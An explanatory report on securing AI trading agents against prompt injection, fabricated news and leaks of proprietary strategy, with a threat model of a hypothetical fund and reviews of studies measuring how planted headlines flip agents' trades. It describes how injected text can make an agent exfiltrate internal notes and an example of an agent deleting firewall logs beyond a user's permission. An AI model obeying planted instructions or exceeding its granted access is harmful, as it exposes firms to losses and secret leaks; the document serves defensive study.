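# Security of AI agents in trading: manipulated market data and leaked strategies

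## What AI agents do in trading firms and what can be attacked

Trading and investment firms use AI agents to read news, company filings and prices, to research investment ideas and, in some cases, to propose or place orders. An agent is a language model (a program trained on a vast amount of text to produce new text, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude) that reads inputs, calls tools and takes several steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Agents create two security risks: someone can manipulate what the agent reads and so skew its analysis or trades, and the agent can disclose the firm's proprietary strategy, which includes the signals, rules, research, positions and planned orders that the firm keeps secret.

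### The agent loop

A run starts when a person or a timer gives the model a task. The model writes a next step, often a request for a tool to fetch a price, search the web or run code. Ordinary software around the model executes the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then chooses another step, and the loop continues until it produces a memo, a forecast or an order. The firm's instructions and a stranger's web page therefore end up in the same input, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell which to follow.

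*The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) describes 44 agents that decide how a large institutional investor should divide its money among 18 asset classes. The first agent downloads economic and market data, searches the web for current readings, and scores growth, inflation, monetary policy and financial conditions. It then writes a file that labels the economy's current phase as expansion, late-cycle, recession or recovery. Each asset class has its own agent, which reads that file before estimating returns. Another 21 agents build competing portfolios from the estimates, criticise each other's work and vote, and a last agent combines the remaining portfolios into one recommendation. People write the investment policy that limits what the agents can do.

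If the first agent picks up one false inflation figure from the web, every later agent inherits it without further effort from the attacker. The voting and peer review might catch the error, but only if a reviewer checks a source other than the shared file.

### Assistants, signal-finders and agents that trade

Agents in finance differ mainly in what happens to their output. A research assistant summarises filings, answers questions about a company, or watches for events that could affect a position. Its output goes to a person and can affect the market only if someone acts on it.

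A signal-finding agent looks for patterns in data that predict returns. AI Street's *Inside Man Group's AlphaGPT* describes one at the hedge fund firm Man Group. The agent states a hypothesis with an economic rationale, writes the code and runs a backtest, which replays the strategy on historical prices. It is not allowed to change the hypothesis after seeing the results. A signal that the firm's investment committee approves goes into live trading, where monitoring tools compare its performance with the research. According to the article's introduction, the agent finishes its backtests before any human sees the output, but the portfolio manager interviewed in the article says that people review every step and that developers read the code line by line. This difference matters for security because it determines how far corrupted data gets through the process before a person checks the work.

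Other agents decide on trades and send the orders, sometimes only after a person approves. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) calls these trader agents and treats signal-finders ("alpha miners", after the industry's word for returns above the market) as a subset, because trader agents often use their signals. Someone securing a firm should keep the two apart, though grouping them is reasonable for a survey of designs. A deceived trader agent can lose money in seconds, while a deceived signal-finder produces a bad rule that the firm may trade on for months. An assistant that cannot trade can still hold more secrets than either.

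### What the agents read

| Kind of data | What it contains | Who produces it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prices and volumes | Trades, quotes, and the order book (the standing offers to buy and sell) | Exchanges, often through a data vendor |
| Computed indicators | Figures derived from other data, such as a share price divided by earnings per share, or an index of recent gains against recent losses | The firm's own software or a vendor's |
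| News | Headlines, articles, press releases | News agencies, publishers, companies |
| Filings | Reports that the law requires companies to submit | The company, through a regulator's website |
| Social posts | Messages on public platforms | Anyone with an account |

The cost of putting false information into these sources varies widely. Moving an exchange price requires money to place real orders, while posting on social media is free. Any errors in the underlying data carry over to the indicators calculated from it.

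In practice, the list of inputs is longer. In The Transcript Desk's *One of the World’s Largest Hedge Funds on Its 86x Growth*, an edited transcript of a podcast that Bloomberg recorded on 7 July 2026, Man Group's technology chief, Gary Collier, and its head of data and AI, Tushara Fernando, describe what the firm uses. It takes in almost a terabyte of price data a day, along with broker research and podcasts. One agent transcribed an interview with a cloud company's head of engineering, and a portfolio manager used the transcript to think about shortages of chips and data-centre space. A third layer, which Fernando calls quite new, gives the models the firm's own institutional knowledge, such as how it runs a backtest, so the same systems can now access both outside text and the firm's secrets.

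### What firms run in late 2026

Man Group's quantitative equity unit said in July 2025 that it had begun using AlphaGPT, according to Bloomberg Law's *Man Group Says Agentic AI Is Now Devising Quant Trading Signals* (2025). A year later, Collier said 15 or 20 AI-devised models had passed the human committee and so could trade clients' money. Man Group's finance chief, Antoine Forterre, told a derivatives industry conference in June 2026 that agents working alongside its human researchers search 40 years of data for predictors of returns, according to FIA's *Man Group's Forterre* (2026).

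*Bridgewater starts $2 billion fund that uses machine learning for decision-making* (Basak, 2024) reports that Bridgewater, another large hedge fund firm, put almost $2 billion into a fund that started in July 2024 and bases its decisions mainly on machine learning. Bridgewater's *AIA Labs* now puts the money under its AI systems at "billions of dollars". Bridgewater disclosed earlier that its AI generates the investment logic for the strategy. These sources do not establish that a language model sends the orders, and machine learning covers much besides language models. Bridgewater's use of agents in research is clearer. *Citadel Securities, Two Sigma and Bridgewater Detail AI Use Cases* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the agents suggest research questions from a store of more than 100 million documents from 135 outside sources, and that the firm saves findings in the store for later use.

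About 95% of Balyasny Asset Management's roughly 180 investment teams use the firm's AI research platform, according to *How Balyasny Asset Management built an AI research engine* (2026), published by OpenAI, which supplies Balyasny. As filings and press releases arrive, one agent there updates the odds that announced mergers will go through, so a false press release could directly distort those odds. Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* (October 2026) reports that some teams at Citadel have built AI versions of themselves that do independent research. In the same report, a Bridgewater partner says that ensuring autonomous agents do not expose the firm to security risks is an unresolved challenge.

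Agents that choose the trades themselves are rarer. The Insider's *Бывшие управляющие Capital Group и Goldman Sachs запускают хедж-фонд* (in Russian, drawing on Bloomberg) describes Poesis, a ten-person firm whose agents pick 80 to 100 large American shares and decide when to buy and sell them. People set the limits and approve the trades. The founders have run it with their own money since August and plan to admit outside clients early in 2027. An exchange-traded fund launched in summer 2026 goes further. Its manager told The Daily Upside, in *From Research Assistant to Portfolio Manager*, that the AI makes the decisions and does not merely assist a portfolio manager.

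How common these uses are depends heavily on the definition. The Daily Upside cites a February survey in which 55% of asset managers reported using AI in the investment process of at least one strategy. Morningstar's *How Active Fund Managers Are Using Generative AI* examined roughly 3,200 strategies and found meaningful integration at fewer than 20 firms. Both can be true, since a firm may use AI somewhere without making it central to how it invests. Most likely, research assistants are widespread, signal-finders are in production at a few quantitative firms, and institutional agents with real authority over orders are still unusual.

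Data vendors have made it much easier to connect agents to their data. FactSet (2025) opened its market data to agents in December 2025 through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to data and tools, after a trial with 45 firms. *Trusted Financial Data for AI* lists Claude, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini among the assistants that could reach LSEG's data by July 2026, including company fundamentals and Reuters News. ASKB, the AI interface of the Bloomberg Terminal, became generally available on 15 October 2026, according to Bloomberg's *The Next Evolution of ASKB* (2026). Clients can let it read their watchlists, files and three months of their chats, which is very useful to analysts but also gives ASKB access to information a competitor would want.

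Retail brokers have gone furthest in letting AI agents place orders. In May 2026, Robinhood released a tool that let technical users connect their own agents. In late September it began offering ready-made agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026). By then customers had opened more than 150,000 agent accounts. eToro, Public and Coinbase also let users connect agents. These are consumer products, so their failures are only indirect evidence about a hedge fund's systems.

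### Why a strategy loses value once others know it

A trading signal earns money because it contains information that the price does not yet reflect. When other traders learn the signal, they buy the same shares, the price moves sooner, and less profit remains for the firm that found it. Fernando describes datasets that stop producing extra returns and become a source of risk, because everybody has them and they move the market.

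*Wall Street's AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading*, in The Straits Times, describes a model by Shuchen Meng and Xupeng Chen of New York University. The model suggests that a signal could lose half its excess return in about 18 months, compared with five to seven years before AI became widespread. If the decay is steady, a signal that earns 4% a year above the market would earn 1% after three years, compared with about 2.8% if the half-life were six years. The model assumes ordinary competition without theft, but a leak works through the same mechanism and starts it earlier.

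Planned orders lose their value faster when leaked. If a firm plans to buy a million shares at $50 and others who learn of the plan push the price up by half a percent before it buys, the firm pays $250,000 more.

Leaks may matter less than this implies. Fernando says that no single code repository at Man Group contains the firm's edge, which comes from combining data, market access, broker relationships and expertise. Someone who stole one signal might be unable to trade on it. This argument is weaker for a firm whose agents connect many of those pieces, because such an agent can disclose how they fit together.

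In the literature on trading agents, "information leakage" mostly means that the model already knows the test data from its training, not that a firm's strategy has leaked. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) showed that the backtest profits this produces vanish on new data.

### Prompt injection and information injection

Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that the agent follows as an instruction. For example, a web page about umbrellas might contain a line asking any AI reader to finish with a pancake recipe, and an assistant summarising the page might add one. The recipe is harmless, but if an agent with access to a trading tool or confidential files followed an outsider's instructions in the same way, the firm could lose money or have its secrets exposed.

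Information injection feeds an agent false content that contains no instructions but that the agent takes as evidence. For example, an agent might read a fabricated headline saying that an umbrella maker has doubled its sales, and raise its forecast of the company's profit. The agent has done its job properly with false information, and a human analyst might well have made the same mistake. A filter that searches for hidden commands would miss the headline because it contains none.

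The same news feed can carry both planted instructions and false claims, such as an invented sales figure, and protecting the feed against one does not protect it against the other. Better separation of instructions from data helps against planted instructions, but a firm also needs a way to check claims quickly enough for the result to be useful.

### False news moved markets before agents

On 25 August 2000 a fake press release announced that the chief executive of Emulex, a maker of computer networking equipment, had resigned and that the company would restate its earnings. Its author, Mark Jakob, had bet that the shares would fall and was losing money. He sent the release through Internet Wire, a distribution service where he had once worked, and established news services repeated it. Emulex lost $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes, according to a study by Wang and Saxena in which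 current AI models still sell in response to the same release. The shares recovered most of the loss that day, but anyone who had sold near the bottom missed the recovery.

The Associated Press episode was shorter and much larger. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the news agency's Twitter account and falsely posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost about $136 billion in roughly three minutes and regained it within minutes of the denial. Checking the source of the message would not have helped, because it came from the agency's own account.

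On 7 April 2025, with markets falling over new American tariffs, posts on X claimed that White House adviser Kevin Hassett had said the president was considering a 90-day tariff pause for every country except China. The S&P 500 gained more than $2 trillion in about ten minutes, then lost most of it when the White House denied the report. CNBC had shown the headline on air, and Reuters had repeated it, citing CNBC. An agent that counted outlets would have found several in agreement, even though they were all repeating the same false claim.

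## Listing who can reach the agent and what it can do

Before testing or defending an agent, a firm needs to list every input the agent reads, everyone who can write to each input, the private data the agent can see, and every action it can take or outside connection it has. The firm can then trace each path from an outsider's text to an order or a disclosure, and rank the paths by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could use them.

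The lists should cover the less obvious components as well as the obvious ones. Six national cyber agencies warn in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that every tool, data source and memory store gives attackers another way in. The guidance, which the American agency CISA (2026) released on 1 May, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Trading a fund's money is hard to fit into that category, so a firm that uses an agent for it is departing from the advice and should at least know exactly what it has connected. Singapore's cyber agency issued its own measures for securing agents on 17 June 2026, but they are voluntary (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

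### Making the lists

The running system's credentials, network permissions and tool settings are a better source for this list than the design document, because they show what the agent can do rather than what someone intended.

For each input, the firm should identify who wrote the text, not just who delivers it. A licensed news feed comes from a vendor under contract, but it also carries press releases that companies wrote, and the false Emulex release of 2000 came through such a service. The list of outside connections is probably the easiest to get wrong, because it should include every request that leaves the firm, even one that only fetches a page.

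Permissions also tend to grow. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an imaginary company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at launch. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool the agent uses and gains all the agent's permissions, which allow the attacker to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent did everything. A firm should therefore redo the lists whenever it adds a tool, and judge each tool by the permissions of the agent that uses it, even if the tool is only a calendar used by an agent that can trade.

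### An example fund

A hypothetical fund holds $200 million in US shares and uses two agents. A research agent reads news, filings and the fund's internal notes, searches the web, and writes memos. A trading agent reads the memos and proposes orders, which a human trader approves before they go to a broker.

| Kind | Item | Agent | Who can write to it or see it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input | Licensed news feed | Research | News agencies, the vendor, and companies whose press releases it carries |
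| Input | Company filings | Research | The company that files them |
| Input | Web pages and search results | Research | Anyone who can publish a page |
| Input and private data | Internal notes | Research | The fund's staff, and the research agent, which saves its memos there |
| Input | Research memos | Trading | The research agent and, through it, everyone above |
| Input | Share prices | Trading | The exchange and the data vendor |
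| Input and private data | Positions and planned orders | Trading | The fund's portfolio system |
| Outside connection | Search queries and page requests | Research | The search company and the owner of each site |
| Outside connection | Calls to the language model | Both | The model supplier, which receives everything in the agent's input |
| Action | Proposed orders | Trading | The trader, then the broker |

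Text from a web page can reach the trading agent in a memo, even though the agent never opens web pages itself. The internal notes can also contain outsiders' claims, because the research agent adds to them. The notes look trustworthy because they are kept inside the firm, so an outsider's claim can reappear weeks later as the fund's own research.

### Private data, untrusted content and an outbound channel

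The research agent has access to private data, reads content that a stranger could have written, and can communicate with the outside world. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that an attacker can use prompt injection to steal data from an agent with all three abilities. The attacker puts instructions in the content the agent reads, directing it to collect the private data and send it out, and the agent may follow them.

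Without private data, the agent would have nothing worth stealing. If strangers could not write to its inputs, they could not instruct it, and without an outbound channel, the data would stay inside the firm. Each of the three is therefore much less dangerous without the other two, and the information-flow rules a firm can later impose work by keeping them apart.

The outbound channel is easy to overlook because an agent can send data out without an email account. A web address can contain text, and the owner of a site sees every address that visitors request. Willison points out that loading an image or showing a user a link to click can also send data out. He describes a tool for the code-hosting site GitHub that had all three abilities, since it could read public comments, open private code and publish changes. Vendors fixed most of the cases he collected by closing the outbound channel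 in their own products, but nobody does this for a firm that itself connects tools from several suppliers.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the last ability to include changing things, such as placing an order. It allows an agent at most two of three abilities in one session: processing untrustworthy input, reaching sensitive systems or private data, and changing things or communicating externally. If an agent needs all three, a person or another reliable check must approve its actions. The example fund's research agent has all three and nobody approves its searches, so it breaks the rule.

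The fund should apply the rule to the two agents as one chain, because the memos that the trading agent reads contain outside text. Taken alone, the trading agent seems to comply, since it reads only those memos, prices and the fund's own records. When the agents are treated as one chain, the trader's approval becomes the check that the rule requires, but Meta concedes that people sometimes confirm warnings without reading them.

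Meta also says the rule, which it designed to guard against the worst results of prompt injection, does not prevent lesser ones such as misinformation in an agent's answer. This gap matters more in trading than in most fields, because an attacker can achieve their goal just by getting a false statement into a fund's memo.

### Attackers by access

The weakest attacker can only post in public. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, define this attacker as someone who can put text on X, Reddit, an investor forum or a fake press-release service, and who knows nothing about the agent's model or instructions. They also assume the attacker cannot change the agent's code, take over an outlet such as Reuters, or trade. The last assumption seems to conflict with their own example, in which the attacker bets on a fall in the share price before posting the bad news. A firm should assume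 that anyone who attacks it this way can also trade.

Even so, in their tests, fabricated information from this attacker changed the agent's decision in 62% of runs on average, compared with 14% for planted instructions. The agent was a small one built to resemble what a retail trader might use, so the percentages do not apply to a fund, but they are a good reason not to rank this attacker last.

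An attacker who breaks into a news or data vendor has more options. They can forge an item under a trusted name, as the hackers of the Associated Press account did in 2013, or delay a true one until it is no longer useful. They might also alter the data for a single client, so that no other client would notice and raise the alarm. Wang and Saxena left compromised outlets out of their tests, so they treat their results as a lower bound.

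Tool suppliers' software runs inside the agent's loop, so a tool can send instructions back to the model along with its results. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that agents more often pick tools with persuasive descriptions. A model supplier sees every prompt, including any notes and positions in it, and can change the model that makes the decisions. Even a large supplier that most firms will reasonably trust not to attack them belongs on the list, because someone could break into it or one of its employees could misuse the access.

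An observer sees the agent's queries or orders but writes nothing. The search company sees what the research agent looks up, and a data vendor sees which companies it asks about. One query about a small drug maker reveals little, but forty queries about its trial results, its lenders and the number of shares on loan suggest that the fund is planning to bet against it. This is mosaic leakage, in which many queries that each look harmless together reveal a secret. In their survey of trading-agent designs, Wang and Saxena describe how someone could also learn a rule-bound agent's habits from its orders in a thinly traded option, publish something that triggers its next order, and take the other side of the trade. They did not test this, and it would be harder in a large company's shares.

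An insider already has legitimate access, and the agent may extend it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an employee who asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clear the firewall's logs in the same request. The agent deletes the logs because it has permission to, even though the employee doesn't. At the example fund, a junior analyst who cannot open the file of planned orders might get its contents by asking an agent that can. An insider can also write a false internal note, which the research agent will probably trust more than a web page.

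### Ranking the paths

An attack path runs from an attacker through an input and one or more agents to an order or a disclosure. To rank a path, the firm needs to know how much it could lose, what access the attacker needs, and which checks could stop the attack. A check should count only if the attacker's text cannot influence it. A second model that reads the same text is therefore weak protection. A size limit in ordinary software is much stronger, since the text cannot change the limit.

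If a false story makes the example fund sell a $4 million position, or 2% of its assets, and it buys the shares back 5% higher after the denial, it loses about $200,000. If the fund's research earns 4% a year above the market, or $8 million, and a leak of the internal notes halves this, the leak costs $4 million in the first year. The leak estimate is much less certain, since a thief may be unable to trade on the notes, but it is large enough to rank disclosure near the top.

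For this fund, the first path to close is the one where a web page causes the research agent to send out internal notes in a page request. Anyone can publish such a page, and nothing blocks the request. The second is false news that leads to an order. Anyone can attempt this too, but a trader has to approve the order. The trader is a weaker check than a system diagram would suggest, because the memo explaining the order relies on the same false story.

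Tampering with the price feed or a tool ranks lower, since the attacker must first break into a supplier. It still belongs on the list, because altered prices go straight to the trading agent without first appearing in a memo that someone might question. Leakage through search queries is the hardest to rank. It needs no attack and happens every day, but each query reveals very little. A fund that trades small companies should probably rank it higher than one that holds the hundred largest companies.

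The ranking would change if the fund let its trading agent send orders without approval. There would then be no check on trades prompted by false news, and the loss would depend on how much the agent could sell before someone noticed.

### What published designs leave open

Wang and Saxena applied a similar analysis, which they call FARSIGHT, to 15 academic designs for trading agents. It covers three attack surfaces: the information an agent reads, the agent itself (its instructions, tools and memory), and the harm a compromised agent can do to others in the market. It also measures robustness by whether an agent can foresee a crash, react to a shock, contain its losses and recover. Two evaluators scored the papers separately using yes-or-no indicators. They agreed on 126 of 135 ratings and settled the rest in discussion.

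| What they rated | What earns full credit | Full | Partial | None |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False or altered information | Recording where each item came from and requiring a second independent source before a trade | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| Planted instructions | Accepting only curated or authenticated input | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| Misuse of tools | Having no tool that can trade | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Corrupted memory | Having no lasting memory | 3 | 9 | 3 |
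| Harm to others | Having no live trading, or being able to detect and isolate a compromised agent | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Foreseeing a crash | Numerical warning signs that trigger an alert automatically | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Reacting to a shock | A halt that does not wait for the model | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| Containing losses | Numerical limits that software enforces by itself | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Recovering | A recovery procedure that a crash sets off, with some review or adjustment | 0 | 7 | 8 |

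The zeros are more informative than the partial scores, because partial credit is easy to earn. For example, having several agents debate a trade counts as a defence against planted instructions, even if no one has tested it against an attack. No paper describes a halt that works without the model, and none both records the origin of its news and requires a second source. A design gets full credit for tools or memory only if it lacks that feature. An agent that trades can therefore never get full credit for tools, however good its defences, so those rows measure exposure more than quality of protection.

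Wang and Saxena audited the seven designs, out of 15, that have official code releases. None of the seven enforces a stop-loss (a rule that sells once a loss reaches a set level) or a position limit outside the model. In TradingAgents, the most widely used of the seven, the model fills in a stop-loss figure, but no software acts on it. The QuantAgent paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but the released code contains neither. This mismatch is the best evidence for making the lists from the running system, because a buyer who read only the paper would list both protections.

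The audit also found that ContestTrade and FinRobot run model-written code directly on the operator's computer, an ability that belongs on any list of actions. Neither uses a sandbox (a sealed-off environment that limits what code can reach). News text goes into the same model input, so a planted headline could lead to an attacker's code running on that computer. When a download fails, one FinRobot tool passes the model an error message that contains the access key for the data service, and few firms would think to list error messages as private data.

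None of the seven releases can send an order, which makes the missing limits less alarming. They become dangerous when someone connects the code to a brokerage account and assumes that it includes risk controls. In the same study's simulated market, a halt and loss limits outside the model kept the agents from causing crashes.

The audit was less thorough than a full security review. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, read each release three times without running it, and simple pattern searches and a second model checked the main findings. The first model had also seen the papers' ratings, which may have biased its ratings of the code towards them. Even so, the code and paper ratings matched in only 39 of 63 cases. In most of the other cases, the code received the better rating, often only because it could not trade.

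None of this shows how well a hedge fund has protected its agents. A rating of "none" means that a paper does not describe a control, and academics who want to show that an agent can pick shares have little reason to describe one. Wang and Saxena argue that private systems probably share these weaknesses, since commercial products have a similar structure and the whole industry values speed. But their examples are mostly products for retail investors, and an institution's orders pass through controls that no research prototype has. For example, American rules require brokers with market access to block orders above preset credit or capital limits. Those limits are meant to protect the broker, and may be far higher than the amount the fund is willing to lose.

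Outsiders cannot tell whether a private system is better or worse than these designs. A firm can still use the table's nine rows as questions about its own agents, provided that someone answers them from the code and settings in use. StockAgent is one of the designs, and its author told the researchers that the team had not considered these issues and would improve the system.

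## Testing how false or altered news changes trades

False news that leads to an order came second on the example fund's list of paths to close. Several research teams have measured how well such attacks work, and two 2026 studies cover them in the most detail. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena gave a trading agent invented news. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov altered real headlines in ways a human reader would not notice. Both teams simulated the trading, and neither tested a hedge fund's own system.

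### Invented news about 15 American stocks

For each decision, Wang and Saxena's agent makes a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model from 2024. The model receives a share's price, technical indicators, the agent's current position, the cash available and a block of news. Its instructions are to trade with the trend, and it answers with buy, sell or hold and a number of shares. The researchers recorded this decision with ordinary news, then added one short planted text and ran the agent ten more times. They calculated the attack success rate (ASR) as follows:

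ASR = (1/R) × Σ 1[dᵣ ≠ d₀]

Here d₀ is the decision without the attack, dᵣ is the decision in attacked run r, and R is the number of attacked runs. Each run counts as 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 if they match, so seven changed decisions in ten runs give a rate of 70%. A different number of shares also counts as a change, but 95% of the successful attacks changed the action itself, for example from hold to sell. When the researchers repeated the test 150 times with ordinary news, the decision never changed, so random variation does not explain the results.

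The main test used 25 fabricated texts and 20 planted instructions on each of 15 stocks. Together with several smaller tests, it produced about 10,000 decisions.

| Planted text | Decisions changed |
| --- | --- |
| Fabricated: one false event | 79.1% |
| Fabricated: false readings of technical indicators | 64.8% |
| Fabricated: one conclusion credited to several sources | 61.6% |
| Fabricated: a one-sided selection of evidence | 52.5% |
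| Fabricated: vague claims about market mood | 50.7% |
| All fabricated information | 61.7% |
| Instruction: a false claim of authority | 22.8% |
| Instruction: an order to change the task | 16.9% |
| Instruction: an attempt to get round the trading rules | 8.9% |
| Instruction: an order to misuse a tool | 6.7% |
| All planted instructions | 13.8% |

This agent has no tools, so orders to misuse one could not work as intended. Excluding these orders raises the average for instructions to 16% and makes fabricated information 3.8 times as effective as instructions, instead of 4.5 times.

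Wang and Saxena attribute the gap to the agent's purpose. An order to ignore the trading rules conflicts with those rules, but the rules require the agent to use evidence such as a report of an executive's arrest. This explanation is plausible, but the 14% is a poor measure of the danger of planted instructions in general, because the researchers used generic texts without refining them and the agent had no confidential files to leak.

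The effective sample is also smaller than 10,000 decisions. The main test covers each stock on a single day, and the ten repeated runs are nearly identical because the researchers set the model to vary its answers very little. Comparisons between stocks are therefore based on 15 cases.

### Which decisions changed

The choice of stock mattered more than the kind of fabrication. False information changed 34% of decisions about Microsoft and 87% of those about Amazon. Much of the difference between stocks seems to come from the trade the agent had planned. False information changed 68% of decisions about the ten stocks the agent would have held and 48% of those about the five it would have bought. Microsoft was one of the ten despite its 34% rate, so the planned trade cannot explain all of the difference. The planned trade also depends on the date. In another test, which used a different day,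 the agent planned to buy Amazon instead of holding it.

False indicator readings had the most uneven effect, changing 91% of hold decisions but only 12% of buy decisions. Wang and Saxena attribute this to the real indicators, which already justified buying. But they describe the false readings as pointing to a rising price, so an agent about to buy had little reason to change its decision, and the 12% is weak evidence that agents resist false readings. A single false event changed 69% of hold decisions and every buy decision.

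The same problem affects a test in which the agent already owned the shares. No attack changed its decision, but only because it would have sold anyway.

A second set of 22 texts imitated particular kinds of event. Over 990 runs, the success rate varied widely:

| Kind of event | Decisions changed |
| --- | --- |
| Regulation and legal action | 66.7% |
| Company leadership and insiders' share dealing | 64.4% |
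| Takeovers, share buybacks and dividends | 58.2% |
| Unusual options trading | 54.4% |
| Economic news | 48.9% |
| Earnings and analysts' opinions | 45.6% |
| General talk about a share | 25.6% |

Within these averages, events of the same kind had very different effects. A rumour about export controls changed 87% of decisions, while a report of an investigation by the US securities regulator changed only 29%. False good news also changed more decisions than false bad news. Reports of better-than-expected earnings changed 71% of decisions, but reports of disappointing earnings changed only 22%, probably because an agent that owns no shares has nothing to sell.

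In 87% of successful attacks, the agent took the action the attacker intended. In most of the others, it cancelled a planned purchase after false bad news, which also suits the attacker. But when successful attacks used general talk about a share, the agent moved in the intended direction only 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

Telling the agent to trade cautiously rather than aggressively reduced the average attack success rate on five stocks from 70% to 28%. Caution stopped every attack on the three stocks the agent would otherwise have held, but 70% of attacks still succeeded on the two it would otherwise have bought. News about one company changed a decision about another only 7% of the time, so an attacker has to write a separate text for each target.

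The attack still succeeded in all 60 runs when the researchers added up to 240 other headlines around the false item. However, the extra headlines were general market commentary, and none contradicted the false claim. A real feed would often carry other reporting on the same company, and an agent might doubt a claim of an arrest if that reporting didn't mention it.

### Credibility cues

Two of the fabricated texts, both reporting serious misconduct by a senior executive, changed the agent's decision on all 15 stocks in every run. With only 15 stocks, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate extends down to 78%.

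Wang and Saxena then changed the wording of several texts, one feature at a time, to see which features affected the agent. Removing either the official source or the words that marked the story as urgent reduced the arrest report's success rate from 100% to 0%, although the claim stayed the same. Describing a claim as unconfirmed cut success by 60% to 80%. Text length made little difference.

The agent apparently judged the report by whether it looked credible and had no way to check whether it was true. This gives a firm little protection, because an attacker can easily cite an official source and write in an urgent tone. Real breaking news has the same features, so a filter that blocked reports with them would also block the news the firm most wants to receive.

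The size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers tested each version on one stock in five runs. Wang and Saxena also cite earlier work on forecasting systems in which the claimed publisher made no difference. A firm should not assume that a news item without an official source is harmless.

### Larger and newer models

GPT-4o-mini was already an old model when the study appeared, but larger models also fell for these texts. Wang and Saxena tried five of their strongest texts on two larger OpenAI models, using five stocks. GPT-4o changed its decision in 44% of cases and GPT-5, which reasons at length before it answers, in 45%, compared with 65% for GPT-4o-mini.

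The two larger models failed in different ways. GPT-4o ignored the false indicator readings and the claim credited to several sources, both of which contradicted the real indicators in its input. It acted on false events 93% of the time, since nothing in its input contradicted them. GPT-5 acted on false events 43% of the time and on false indicators 60% of the time. It ignored the arrest report for the two stocks it would otherwise have held, but this is weak evidence of good judgement because the same report often changed its decision on the other three. With so few stocks and texts, the one-point difference between the two models is not meaningful.

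In those tests the researchers had labelled the planted text as adversarial, which can make a model look safer than it is. When they removed the label and placed the text among ordinary headlines, four low-cost models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic changed between 46% and 72% of their decisions. This test used the texts that had worked best on the original agent, so the figures do not represent the average attack.

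In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena tested three newer models that already held a position: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three sold the whole position after one fake headline, and did the same after the Emulex press release of 2000.

*One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) is the broadest test of recent models, but it measures forecasts rather than orders. Zhang and Stadie asked five models 183 questions about stock returns and placed one invented news article among the five passages each model read. The article contained no instructions or prediction. Three of the models together reversed 82% of the forecasts that had pointed against the direction the article implied. The rates for all five ranged from 75% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 97% for Grok 4.20. Rerunning the question without the article reversed 17%, so some of the effect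 is noise.

Zhang and Stadie also ran a comparison that the trading studies lack. They replaced the invented article with a real one that the system had not yet read, which changed 22% of decisions, compared with 64% for the invented article. This comparison matters because a trading agent is supposed to react to news, so some of what looks like a successful attack is just the agent responding to new information. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers wrote each invented article to bear on the question, and a real article from the archive might be less relevant.

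The models followed the invented articles even though the articles named no real journalist or news outlet. This suggests that the credibility cues in the earlier study are not necessary when the false report is a full article. They may matter more in a 30-word post, where there is little else to judge by.

An article has no effect unless the system finds it. Zhang and Stadie added their articles to an archive of several thousand passages and let the systems search for themselves. Four simple search methods found an added article in 2% to 4% of runs, and a fifth did in 15%. Two systems that send out many searches found it in about 90% of runs. One was the AIA Forecaster from Bridgewater's AIA Labs, which the researchers rebuilt from its published description. They did not test the system that Bridgewater runs.

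Reading more widely also diluted the false article, making it one of about 22 passages instead of one of five. When they ran their own searches, the two systems reversed 33% and 41% of the forecasts that opposed the article. These rates are well below 82% but still high for an attacker who knows only the question and publishes one article.

None of these studies tested the strongest models available in December 2026. A more capable model may detect more inconsistencies, but it cannot verify from the text alone whether a company's chief executive was arrested last night. The agent would need permission and time to check another source.

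### What the attacks did to profits

Changing an agent's decision does not necessarily make it lose money. Wang and Saxena ran their agent day by day over two months of historical prices for six stocks, with $10,000 of its own money and $10,000 of borrowed money for each stock. A single false news item made almost no difference to the final balance. They then repeated the attack throughout the two months, using false good news in one set of runs and false bad news in another.

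Each piece of false good news led the agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000. The accounts finished an average of $1,309 higher than without the attack, because most of the shares rose. The gain was $4,904 for Micron and averaged $590 for the other five stocks. The extra buying also made the accounts riskier, deepening their largest fall from a peak by an average of 7.9 percentage points. False bad news cost the accounts an average of $309, mainly because it kept the agent out of shares that later rose.

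The attacker therefore controlled the direction of the trades, but whether they made money depended on the market. To profit, the attacker would also need to trade, for example by buying before the agent did and selling once its orders had raised the price. A $16,000 order barely moves a large company's share price. A fund's order could move it much more, but a fund is less likely to let an agent spend 80% of its money on one stock.

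Profit is therefore an unreliable way to detect an attack, since a firm could be under attack for weeks and see its returns improve. Zhang and Stadie found a similar problem with forecasts. Average accuracy hardly changed under attack because the direction the attacker had chosen was sometimes right.

### Altered headlines in a rule-based trading system

In the system that Rizvani and colleagues built, the language model only scores headlines and a fixed rule decides the trades, so the model has much less freedom than an agent. The system trades ten large American stocks and combines two signals for each.

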